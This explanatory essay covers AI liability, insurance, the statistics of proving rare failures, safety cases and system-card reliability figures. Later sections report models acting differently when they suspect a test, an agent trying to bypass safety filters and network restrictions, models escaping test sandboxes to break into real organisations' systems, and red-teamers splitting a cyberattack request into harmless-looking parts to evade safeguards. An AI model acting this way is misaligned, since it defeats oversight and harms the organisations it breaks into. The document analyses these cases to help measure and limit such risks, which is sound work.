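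Promising compensation doesn't make every error acceptable. Money can support the family of someone who has died, but it can't compensate the victim, and a payment that arrives after an eviction may not get the household its home back. Still, compensation would remove most of the unfairness of many smaller errors.

Moral theories differ on whether victims are owed compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view, which judges a practice only by people's prospects before any harm occurs, can't explain why they are. If a risky practice improves everyone's prospects, nobody has a strong objection to it beforehand, even if it offers no compensation. The unlucky person's complaint arises only after the harm, so the ex ante view can't count it. This is a serious gap, because many people accept everyday risks such as traffic partly on the understanding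 that those who get hurt will receive help.

Paying compensation also affects which systems get deployed. If each false flag does £600 of harm, the fraud screen does £5.97 million of harm in total and brings in £4.5 million. A department that pays nothing to the people it wrongly flags would count only the £4.5 million and consider the system a success. If it had to compensate them, it would lose almost £1.5 million and switch the system off.

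### Negligence and strict liability

The law makes operators pay for some errors but not others. Under a negligence rule, a victim must show that the operator failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave a famous formula for this in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings in New York harbour while nobody was on board. An owner is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

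B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the amount by which it reduces the probability of an accident, and L is the loss if the accident happens. A precaution that costs $1 million and removes a 10% chance of a $50 million loss is required, because it costs less than the expected loss of $5 million. If it cost $6 million, the owner could leave it out without being negligent, and the victims would bear any loss.

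Under strict liability, the operator pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Suppose a robot delivery company earns $4 million a year before safety spending and liability. Its robots do $9 million of harm to bystanders, and a safety measure that costs $1 million would reduce this to $5 million. If the company cares only about profit, the results are:

| Rule | What the company does | Company's profit | Losses left with bystanders | Overall result |
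|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Deploys without the measure | $4 million | $9 million | −$5 million |
| Negligence | Deploys with the measure | $3 million | $5 million | −$2 million |
| Strict liability | Does not deploy | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the negligence rule, the company takes the precaution because it costs less than the $4 million of harm it prevents. But the company then owes nothing for the remaining $5 million of harm, so it deploys a service that does more harm than good. The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1980 that negligence rules encourage people to be careful, while strict liability also makes them consider whether to do the activity at all, and how much.

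Strict liability can deter useful systems too. If customers gained another $3 million a year that the company couldn't capture in higher prices, deployment with the safety measure would be worth $1 million overall, yet the company would still refuse to deploy. How well strict liability deters harm also depends on whether victims claim. If only a tenth of the losses led to successful claims, the company would deploy without the safety measure, pay $900,000 and keep $3.1 million. Victims of an AI system may have particular trouble claiming if they don't know that a system made the decision or can't show what went wrong.

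For driverless cars, Koopman and Widen want a rule based on how people drive. If a person would be negligent for running a red light, the manufacturer should be responsible when its computer driver runs one, whatever the fleet's overall record. In their words, someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". The rule fits how courts treat human drivers, and it gives victims a simpler case to prove than a software defect claim. It would not cover harm from errors that no human driver would make. Product liability is more useful for those.

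Britain has tried to get injured people paid quickly. Under its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car injures someone while driving itself, the insurer pays them without their first having to prove a fault in the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

### European law and AI insurance

The European Union has chosen a form of strict liability for AI products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line with its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

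The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A good average safety record does not automatically meet this test, so a self-driving car that crashes much less often than human drivers could still be defective if it fails to recognise a closed lane.

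The directive is also meant to help claimants who can't see inside a complex system. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that one is likely. Manufacturers can also be liable for faults they introduce later through software updates.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. A patient injured by a medical AI could therefore bring a claim, but a family whose benefits stopped because of a false fraud flag generally could not, and would have to rely on other law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier,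 but withdrew it in 2025.

Manufacturers may also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when they sold the product, although member states can restrict this defence. The defence could cover some of the least predictable AI errors.

A right to compensation is worth little if the operator can't pay. A start-up with $1 million in assets that causes $20 million of harm will go bankrupt and leave its victims with most of the loss, so it has less reason to be careful than if it had to pay for all the harm. Insurance can cover the victims' losses, and a premium that rises with the risk gives the operator a reason to reduce it.

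Some insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, which drafts forms for much of the industry. The exclusions are optional, so two businesses that use the same chatbot may have very different cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some other types of policy, which applies to almost any use of AI. One reason for insurers' caution is that thousands of businesses may rely on the same model, so a single fault could lead to thousands of claims on the same day, which would be harder for an insurer to survive than one very expensive claim.

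Others sell insurance specifically for AI failures. The reinsurer Munich Re has done so since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla's policy pays for claims when a system performs worse than the insurer initially expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A single mistake isn't enough to trigger it. A business with this policy could therefore be uninsured for a rare, disastrous error by a system whose average accuracy hadn't fallen.

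## How much testing shows that an error is rare

Insurers, courts and developers need to know how often a system makes its worst errors. For a rare error, the main evidence is often a run of tests in which it never happened. Such a run limits how high the error's rate could plausibly be, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of its uses, and a developer tests it on n independent cases that are typical of those uses. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

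(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is very close to e^(−np). That makes np about −ln 0.05, which is 3.0, so:

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, a developer whose system completes 3,000 tests without a failure can claim with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Claiming a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

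*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a 2025 study of scheming, the covert pursuit of hidden aims, which found no misgrading by one OpenAI model in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with any rate up to about 1 in 930, so it does not show that the rate is zero.

The bound also carries a 5% risk of error. If 20 developers each ran 3,000 tests on a system that fails once in 1,000 uses, on average one of them would see no failures. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6. If the tests produce one failure, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if they produce two, it rises to about 6.3/n.

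To show that a system will fail less than once in a given number of uses, on average, a developer needs to run three times that many tests without a failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure rate of 1 in a million would mean more than 2,500 failures a day. To show by testing alone that failures would average less than one a day, the developer would need more than 7.5 billion tests without a failure, equal to three days of ChatGPT messages.

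### Thirty versions of the same prompt

Test prompts are rarely independent. Developers often write a template, such as a request for help with a forged document, and vary the names and other details. If a model handles one version safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so each extra version adds less information than an unrelated prompt would.

The effective sample size is the number of independent tests that would carry as much information as the tests actually run. For n tests in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ between results in the same group:

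effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

This has the same form as the formula for the effective number of judges on a panel. For 3,000 prompts made from 100 templates, with 30 prompts each, it gives:

| Correlation within a template | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the developer can rule out only failure rates above 1.5%, rather than those above 0.1%. Writing new templates would help, but writing more versions of the existing ones would make little difference, since they could never raise the effective sample size above 200.

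The formula is only approximate when there are no failures. In one standard model, where each template has its own failure rate, the bound at a correlation of 0.5 would be about 0.75%, still more than seven times the bound for independent tests. A clean run also gives no direct evidence about the correlation, because there are no failures to compare. The developer has to estimate it from other evidence, such as near misses or the failures of an earlier model.

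### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers who work on life-critical software met this problem decades ago. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a program fails about once in 10 billion hours, so even seeing one failure would take a very long time:

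| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

By the rule of three, showing that the program meets the target would take a clean run three times as long.

Butler and Finelli also checked whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experimental program, removing six bugs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after engineers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

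Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem from the point of view of someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is then:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without an error, there is a 95% chance of another 53 error-free hours, a 50% chance of another 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of another million.

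When a program fails, its developers can't just fix the fault and keep adding to the earlier test count, because the fix may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to be confident in a fix is to run the new version for a long time. The problem is worse for a language model, because retraining can change its behaviour on any request.

Driverless cars have a much less demanding target, but road testing is slow. American roads have about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would need about 273 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12 and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are slightly better than human drivers takes far longer, because it means telling two similar rates apart. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra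 and Paddock, 2016) put the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, and concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release. Waymo built up its 271 million driverless miles only by carrying passengers for years.

Language models are easier to test in that a developer can run thousands of copies at once and get an answer from each in seconds, so 3 million tests are feasible. Butler and Finelli recognised that fast testing could help with systems that rarely receive inputs. A program that gets one input a month in use, and takes a tenth of a second to test, could meet their target after 16 days of testing. But they warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, and it certainly does when a chemist has to read the answer.

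Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt about such tests is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is right. The two researchers also rejected the idea of one fixed limit to what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on the other evidence available.

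### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three assumes no prior knowledge of the system. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, objects to this assumption in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Nobody would build a driverless car without taking many precautions, so there is already some reason for confidence before it drives a mile, and the useful question is how much confidence the driving adds.

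Bayes' rule gives the answer. Suppose a system is either good, failing once in a million uses, or bad, failing once in 1,000. The developer then runs 3,000 clean, independent tests. A good system would almost certainly pass them all, while a bad one would have a 5% chance. The expected failure rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by how likely each is:

| Chance that the system is bad, before testing | Expected failures per million uses, before testing | After 3,000 clean tests |
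|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 101 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 501 | 48 |

Someone who starts with 1% can now reasonably expect about 1.5 failures per million, far below the rule of three's limit of 1,000 per million, so ignoring good engineering evidence would be wasteful. But a sceptic who started with 50% and saw the same tests expects about 30 times as many failures.

More tests would settle this disagreement, since all three people would expect about one failure per million after 10,000 clean tests. But they also have to agree on how often a bad system fails. If it fails once in 100,000 uses instead of once in 1,000, then 10,000 clean tests only reduce the sceptic's probability that the system is bad from 50% to 48%.

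Littlewood and Strigini drew the same lesson in 1993. Someone who can test a program for only 1,000 hours, but wants to show that it will typically run for a million without failing, must essentially believe that it will before testing starts. As the mailing-list post acknowledges, confidence after a period of safe driving still depends heavily on prior confidence.

A developer might point to its record to justify a strong prior. If its last ten models all turned out to be safe, and we knew nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of being safe. That leaves an 8% chance that it isn't, which is a lot if the worst errors are catastrophic. The 8% is probably too low, because the formula assumes that the new model is no harder to make safe than the old ones.

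### Ten thousand answers to one question

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request today may answer it tomorrow. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this randomness in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. They first had each model answer every request once, using the most probable word at every step. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, and another model marked them all.

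| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A benchmark that takes one answer per question would show that four of these models almost never give a harmful answer. But given enough attempts, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to nearly three-quarters of the requests.

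Some of the increase could come from marking errors. A marker that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never gave one. Olmo's result suggests that the marker is better than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Even if all of Olmo's flagged answers were marking errors, the marker would be wrong only about once in 50,000 answers. Still, measuring very rare failures requires very accurate marking.

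Sampling 10,000 answers to every question is also expensive, and 10,000 is still too few to measure a rate of 1 in a million. Researchers have therefore developed several ways to estimate such rates without waiting for failures to occur by chance.

### Extrapolating from the worst questions

One approach extrapolates from the test questions most likely to cause a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test question produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it has not yet done so. They take the ten highest probabilities and plot them on a logarithmic scale against how rare such questions are in the test set. The points tend to lie on a straight line, which can be extended to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of questions.

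The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to predict how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 questions was to elicit such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the questions, was too low 72% of the time, so it would more often falsely reassure developers.

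Besides the risk from the worst single question, small risks add up across many questions. If 100,000 questions each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, at least one almost certainly will. Jones and colleagues' method can also forecast this combined risk. However, a line through ten points can change a good deal with the choice of test questions, and the experiments extended it by at most a factor of about 1,000.

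### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling makes failures common enough to count and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues add a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, which makes it more willing to give harmful answers. They sample from this unsafe version and give each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability of the answer under the real model / probability under the unsafe version

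The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of answers. Suppose the real model fails once in 10,000 answers and the unsafe version once in ten, and every harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version. Then 500 answers from the unsafe version will include about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.001. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the real model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

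In Angell and colleagues' experiments, this gave about the same estimates as direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjusted the model's weights instead of its activations. They tested their method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. But the models were small by current standards, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and estimates could still be far off. On the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events this rare fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

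The method's weakness is that the unsafe version may fail in different ways from the real model. If the real model usually leaks a password in an error message, while the unsafe version nearly always prints it openly, a sample of a few hundred answers may be full of failures but contain no error messages. The estimate will then be far too low.

### Copying answers that look dangerous

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling only from the real model. Their program starts many answers at once and pauses at intervals to check the model's internal state for signs that an answer may turn out badly. It makes extra copies of the answers that show these signs and drops some of the others.

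For example, the program might start 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. If ten look dangerous after the first sentence, it could split each into ten copies, each with a tenth of the original weight, and continue the copies separately. It would also drop some of the other answers and add their weight to those that remain. At the end, it adds up the weights of the harmful answers to get its estimate. The estimate is correct on average even if the warning signs are useless, though the method then saves no work.

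Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use a related idea to study rare inputs. They break a very unlikely event into a series of more likely steps. If there are six steps, and one in ten of the cases that reach each step passes it, the probability of passing all six is 1 in a million. They apply this to the internal activations of very small models, so the result also depends on how well they describe the activations that real inputs produce.

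*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which works on complete answers. The method repeatedly cuts an answer short and has the model rewrite the rest, keeping changes in a way that favours unusual text. It then corrects for this bias. The paper demonstrates the method on a tiny model that writes children's stories. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it didn't find any.

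### Making failures common, then working backwards

In October 2026, Reichherzer and colleagues published a method for checking whether safety training has worked. Their method, ALE, needs both the original model and the version with safety training. At each word, it compares the probabilities that the two models assign, and then exaggerates the difference in the unsafe direction:

log p_α = log p_original + α × (log p_original − log p_trained) − a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

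An α of −1 gives the trained model, and an α of 0 gives the original. Values above 0 give models less safe than either. The researchers find a value at which failures are common and measure the failure rate there. They then use the word probabilities in the failures they collected to estimate how steeply the rate changes with α, and extrapolate the rate back to −1.

In the paper's main example, the trained model is supposed to compare two secret tokens without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. At an α of 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts (12%). The trained model is 5.5 steps from that point. If each step reduced the failure rate by a factor of five, the trained model would fail about once in 58,000 attempts. If the factor were only four, it would fail about once in 17,000, so a modest error in the slope can greatly change the estimate.

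In 37 of 41 cases, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. ALE worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with only about 1,000 marked answers, whereas direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. However, all the tests used short pieces of code and one model, Qwen3-8B. On the more complex tasks, the two worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high.

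Importance sampling was more accurate on simple tasks with one obvious way to fail, but its estimates were far off on some harder tasks. In one case, its estimate was about 77 times too low because the unsafe model did not fail in any of the ways the trained model did. ALE's estimate for the same case was only 31% too high. A developer who used both methods on the same answers could treat a large disagreement between the estimates as a warning that at least one is wrong.

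### What these estimates don't cover

None of these methods makes a model safer, and they measure only the failures that a developer has told the marker to look for. A program that flags unsafe comparisons of secret tokens won't detect that the same code deletes a file. A developer could therefore have excellent estimates for 50 kinds of failure and still release a model that fails in another way.

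The marker's errors matter more as failures become rarer. If it misses half the failures, the upper bound after a clean run doubles to 6/n. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 when the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, only about 1% of its flags will be correct. This is the base-rate problem again, so someone would have to check the flagged answers by hand.

#### Different questions after release

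A test measures the failure rate for a particular mix of uses. Suppose a model fails on 1% of questions about combining two medicines, and one test question in 100,000 is of this kind. These failures add 1 in 10 million to the measured failure rate. If a pharmacy chain then adopts the model and such questions rise to one in 1,000, these failures add 1 in 100,000 to the failure rate in use, which is 100 times as much even though the model hasn't changed.

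Jones and colleagues say they did not study such shifts. They suggest using questions from earlier customers or a small trial release, but note that attackers may adapt to a new model and that new abilities may attract new uses. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so even an exact estimate for one wording may be wrong for another.

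The conditions of use can also change. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that turned off traffic signals. Some of Waymo's cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on, and the company suspended its service for the day. Millions of miles driven with working signals would have been little help in predicting this.

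#### Models that suspect a test

A language model may also behave differently when it suspects that it is being tested. The 2025 scheming study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models often recognised that their alignment was being tested, and that this awareness made them less likely to act covertly.

If a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 300 of a developer's 3,000 clean tests provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in real use then rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the model recognises every test, the results put no limit on that rate. Neither more tests of the same kind nor the methods above would help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

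The bias can go the other way if a model takes a risk in a test because nothing real appears to be at stake. In either case, developers need tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary work, or evidence from ordinary work. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method after release, by tracking how close the worst real requests come to producing a failure. This would also help when the system's uses change, but some people may be harmed before the developer has enough data.

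### When the unlikely rate decides

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the price of an error. Suppose each use of a system is worth £1. The developer thinks there is a 90% chance that it fails once in a million uses and a 10% chance that it fails once in 10,000. The table shows the cost of failures per use:

| Price of one failure | If it fails once in a million | If it fails once in 10,000 | Expected cost |
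|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £0.001 | £0.10 | £0.01 |
| £100,000 | £0.10 | £10 | £1.09 |
| £10 million | £10 | £1,000 | £109 |

At a price of £1,000, the developer should deploy the system even if the higher failure rate is correct. At £10 million, it should not deploy even if the lower rate is correct. At £100,000, the lower rate, which the developer thinks is more likely, gives a cost of £0.10, below the £1 benefit. But the expected cost across both rates is £1.09, so the developer should hold the system back. About 92% of that expected cost comes from the higher rate, which the developer thinks is unlikely.

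More testing is also most valuable at this price. If the system passed 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the chance that it has the higher failure rate would fall from 10% to 4%. The expected cost would fall to £0.49, and the developer could then deploy the system. The same tests would not change the decision at either of the other two prices.

A more cautious regulator might require the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to be below the break-even rate, which is 1 in 100,000 when a failure costs £100,000. That would take 300,000 tests without a failure. The rule is easy to check and doesn't depend on anyone's prior beliefs, so it is attractive when the developer has an interest in being optimistic. But it would block a very safe system that nobody had tested enough, and if current practice is dangerous, the delay could do more harm than the system would.

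How much harm an error could do also affects which estimation method to use. Parulekar and Liu found that their method did better than an older one in most of their models when they treated overestimates and underestimates as about equally bad. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better, because it tended to overestimate. A method that errs on the high side may be the better choice for a failure that could kill someone.

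An estimate like ALE's, which is usually within a factor of three of the truth, may be precise enough for some decisions but not for others. If the estimated failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the system breaks even at 1 in 10,000, being off by a factor of three won't change the decision. If the system breaks even at 1 in 50,000, the true rate could be on either side of that, so the developer still doesn't know whether to release it.

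## Reliability figures in AI safety cases

Even a precise failure rate isn't enough for a board or a regulator to decide whether to approve a system. Someone has to argue from the rate to a conclusion about safety, and engineers do this in a safety case. The conclusion is called the claim, for example that a chatbot is acceptably safe for adults who ask about their health. The evidence includes test results, incident records and design documents. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

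Safety cases developed in British industries where one accident can kill many people. In 1988 explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and this became law in 1992. Operators then had to identify the dangers themselves and show they had controlled them, instead of only following detailed rules.

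People can write a safety case without thinking hard about safety. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and missed the danger of fuel reaching a very hot pipe.

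### Safety cases for AI

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments an AI developer could make: that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even without controls, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. Later that year the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, helped write a template for the first kind of argument. The template lists ways an attacker might use a model for hacking, along with test tasks that represent each one. Failure at those tasks counts as evidence that the model is too weak to help much. In 2025 the institute's researchers helped sketch a case based on controls, in which a test team deliberately makes a model misbehave and checks whether the monitoring catches it.

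The inability argument is the easiest of these to support, because a tester can watch a model fail at the dangerous task. Once a model can do the task, the developer has to show that it almost never will, which requires evidence about rare errors.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight numbered claims, much like a safety case, about the danger of a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects it everywhere and that Anthropic hasn't noticed. Four smaller claims support this one, covering the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with adversarial training, how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Based on any one of these alone, Anthropic rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

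The combined strength of four moderate reasons depends on whether they are independent. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at one to one, and each piece of evidence divides them by four. Four independent pieces reduce the probability to 0.4%. If all four would be wrong for the same reason, they add little to what one piece provides, and the probability is still about 20%. Models recognising that they are being tested could be such a reason, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its argument that this may be more common than it believes.

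### From 99.53% to "safe to release"

When users of Anthropic's own app, claude.ai, send Claude Fable 5.1 a clearly harmful request, the model responds harmlessly 99.53% of the time, according to Anthropic. To conclude from this headline reliability figure that the model was safe to release, a reader would also have to accept that:

1. the graders marked the responses correctly;
2. the test requests resemble the harmful requests that real users send;
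3. the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test;
4. responses that are harmless one at a time are also harmless together;
5. the harmful responses that remain are few enough, mild enough and not concentrated on the same people;
6. releasing the model is better than the alternatives, such as keeping the previous one.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* argues that outsiders should be able to follow a developer's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Otherwise, it says, readers get "a summary of institutional judgement".

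Tests by Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired, showed how the fourth step can fail. The testers spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. Requests that stated this aim triggered the safeguards. In ten sessions, the testers instead split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational, and in four of these they got a working attack after a weaker model supplied the missing parts. A grader who marked Fable's answers one by one could have passed them all. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, so the added danger may be small.

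### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A system card typically reports several rates, each with its own denominator:

| Figure | Denominator | Test cases | Margin quoted with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.53% harmless responses (Fable 5.1 on claude.ai) | Prompts | Single, clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages | ±0.08 points |
| 0.34% refusals of benign requests (Fable 5.1 on claude.ai) | Prompts | Acceptable requests on sensitive subjects, same areas and languages | ±0.06 points |
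| Under 0.01% attempts to get round restrictions (Claude Opus 5) | Monitored completions, or single outputs of the model | Anthropic's internal use | None |
| 91.5% refusals (GPT-6 Astra) | Requests | Attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks | None |

These rates don't weight errors by severity, so a response with slightly too much detail about drugs counts as much as one that helps somebody plan a murder.

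The mix of prompts matters more than the margin of error. If ±0.08 points is a 95% interval, it is as precise as an estimate from about 28,000 independent prompts. But it covers only sampling error among prompts of this kind, and real users may send a very different mix.

Removing claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic adds to every conversation there, raised the same model's rate of harmful responses from 0.47% to 5.33% and lowered its rate of refusing benign requests from 0.34% to zero. Whether the prompt is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad each error is. If one sensitive request in 100 is clearly harmful, the prompt is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least seven times as bad as a needless refusal. If one in 1,000 is, a harmful answer has to be about 70 times as bad. Most people would probably accept either ratio for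 help with violence, but perhaps not for a borderline answer about drugs.

Anthropic ran these tests without the filters it applies to Fable in real use. The results therefore understate how often responses are harmless, since the filters would stop some harmful answers. They also understate how often users get needless refusals, since the filters would block some harmless requests. The filters caused most of the trouble that biologists had with Fable 5, and users whose work triggers them will get needless refusals more often than the reported 0.34%.

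Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.30% of single requests about suicide and self-harm, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations with a simulated user. The system prompt raised the second figure to 94%. The two tests use different standards, and one poor reply can make a whole conversation count as a failure. But people in crisis often talk at length, so the results from longer conversations are more relevant to them.

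The conversation tests are also much smaller. The 60% has a margin of error of 14 points, which corresponds to about 47 independent conversations if it is a 95% interval. On claude.ai, the older Fable 5 scored 100% on this test and Fable 5.1 scored 94%. The difference may not reflect a real decline, because a perfect score on 47 conversations is compatible with a failure rate of about 6%, by the rule of three. A new test of whether models will help with covert political influence has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If the correlation within a scenario is 0.5, the 160 conversations are equivalent to about 29 independent ones.

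### Unauthorised actions

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company had caught occasional attempts to bypass safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an aim of its own.

An agent may produce hundreds of completions in one task. If a task takes 200, and each has an independent 0.01% chance of including an attempt at a harmful action, about 2% of tasks will include at least one. A manager deciding whether to give the agent access to company accounts needs to know the rate per task and how many attempts the monitoring missed. If the monitoring caught only half of them, the true rate would be about twice the measured rate.

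Six days after that card's date, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had begun reviewing its old test records after OpenAI reported that some of its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The break-ins happened during tests rather than ordinary internal use, so they don't contradict the 0.01% figure. But they show why severity needs its own entry, since a large number of harmless completions doesn't make a break-in less serious for the organisation affected.

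According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate is 91.5%, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, six tries at Astra would give about the same chance of success as one try at Sol, roughly 41%. OpenAI also uses filters and looks for suspicious accounts, which may stop an attacker before the sixth try.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider the clean results together with the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring, and the signs that the model recognises tests.

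### Where judgement decides

The cards compare these rates with earlier models' rates more than with a pass mark. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses about 74% more often than Fable 5, and Anthropic still released it. It did worse than the newer Opus 5 mostly on requests about illegal drugs, where it tended to refuse the main request and then offer details meant to reduce harm. Anthropic says that it grades such answers strictly and that the system prompt prevents many of them. This is a sensible way to treat a drop in an average, but it relies on a judgement about severity, which the rate doesn't measure.

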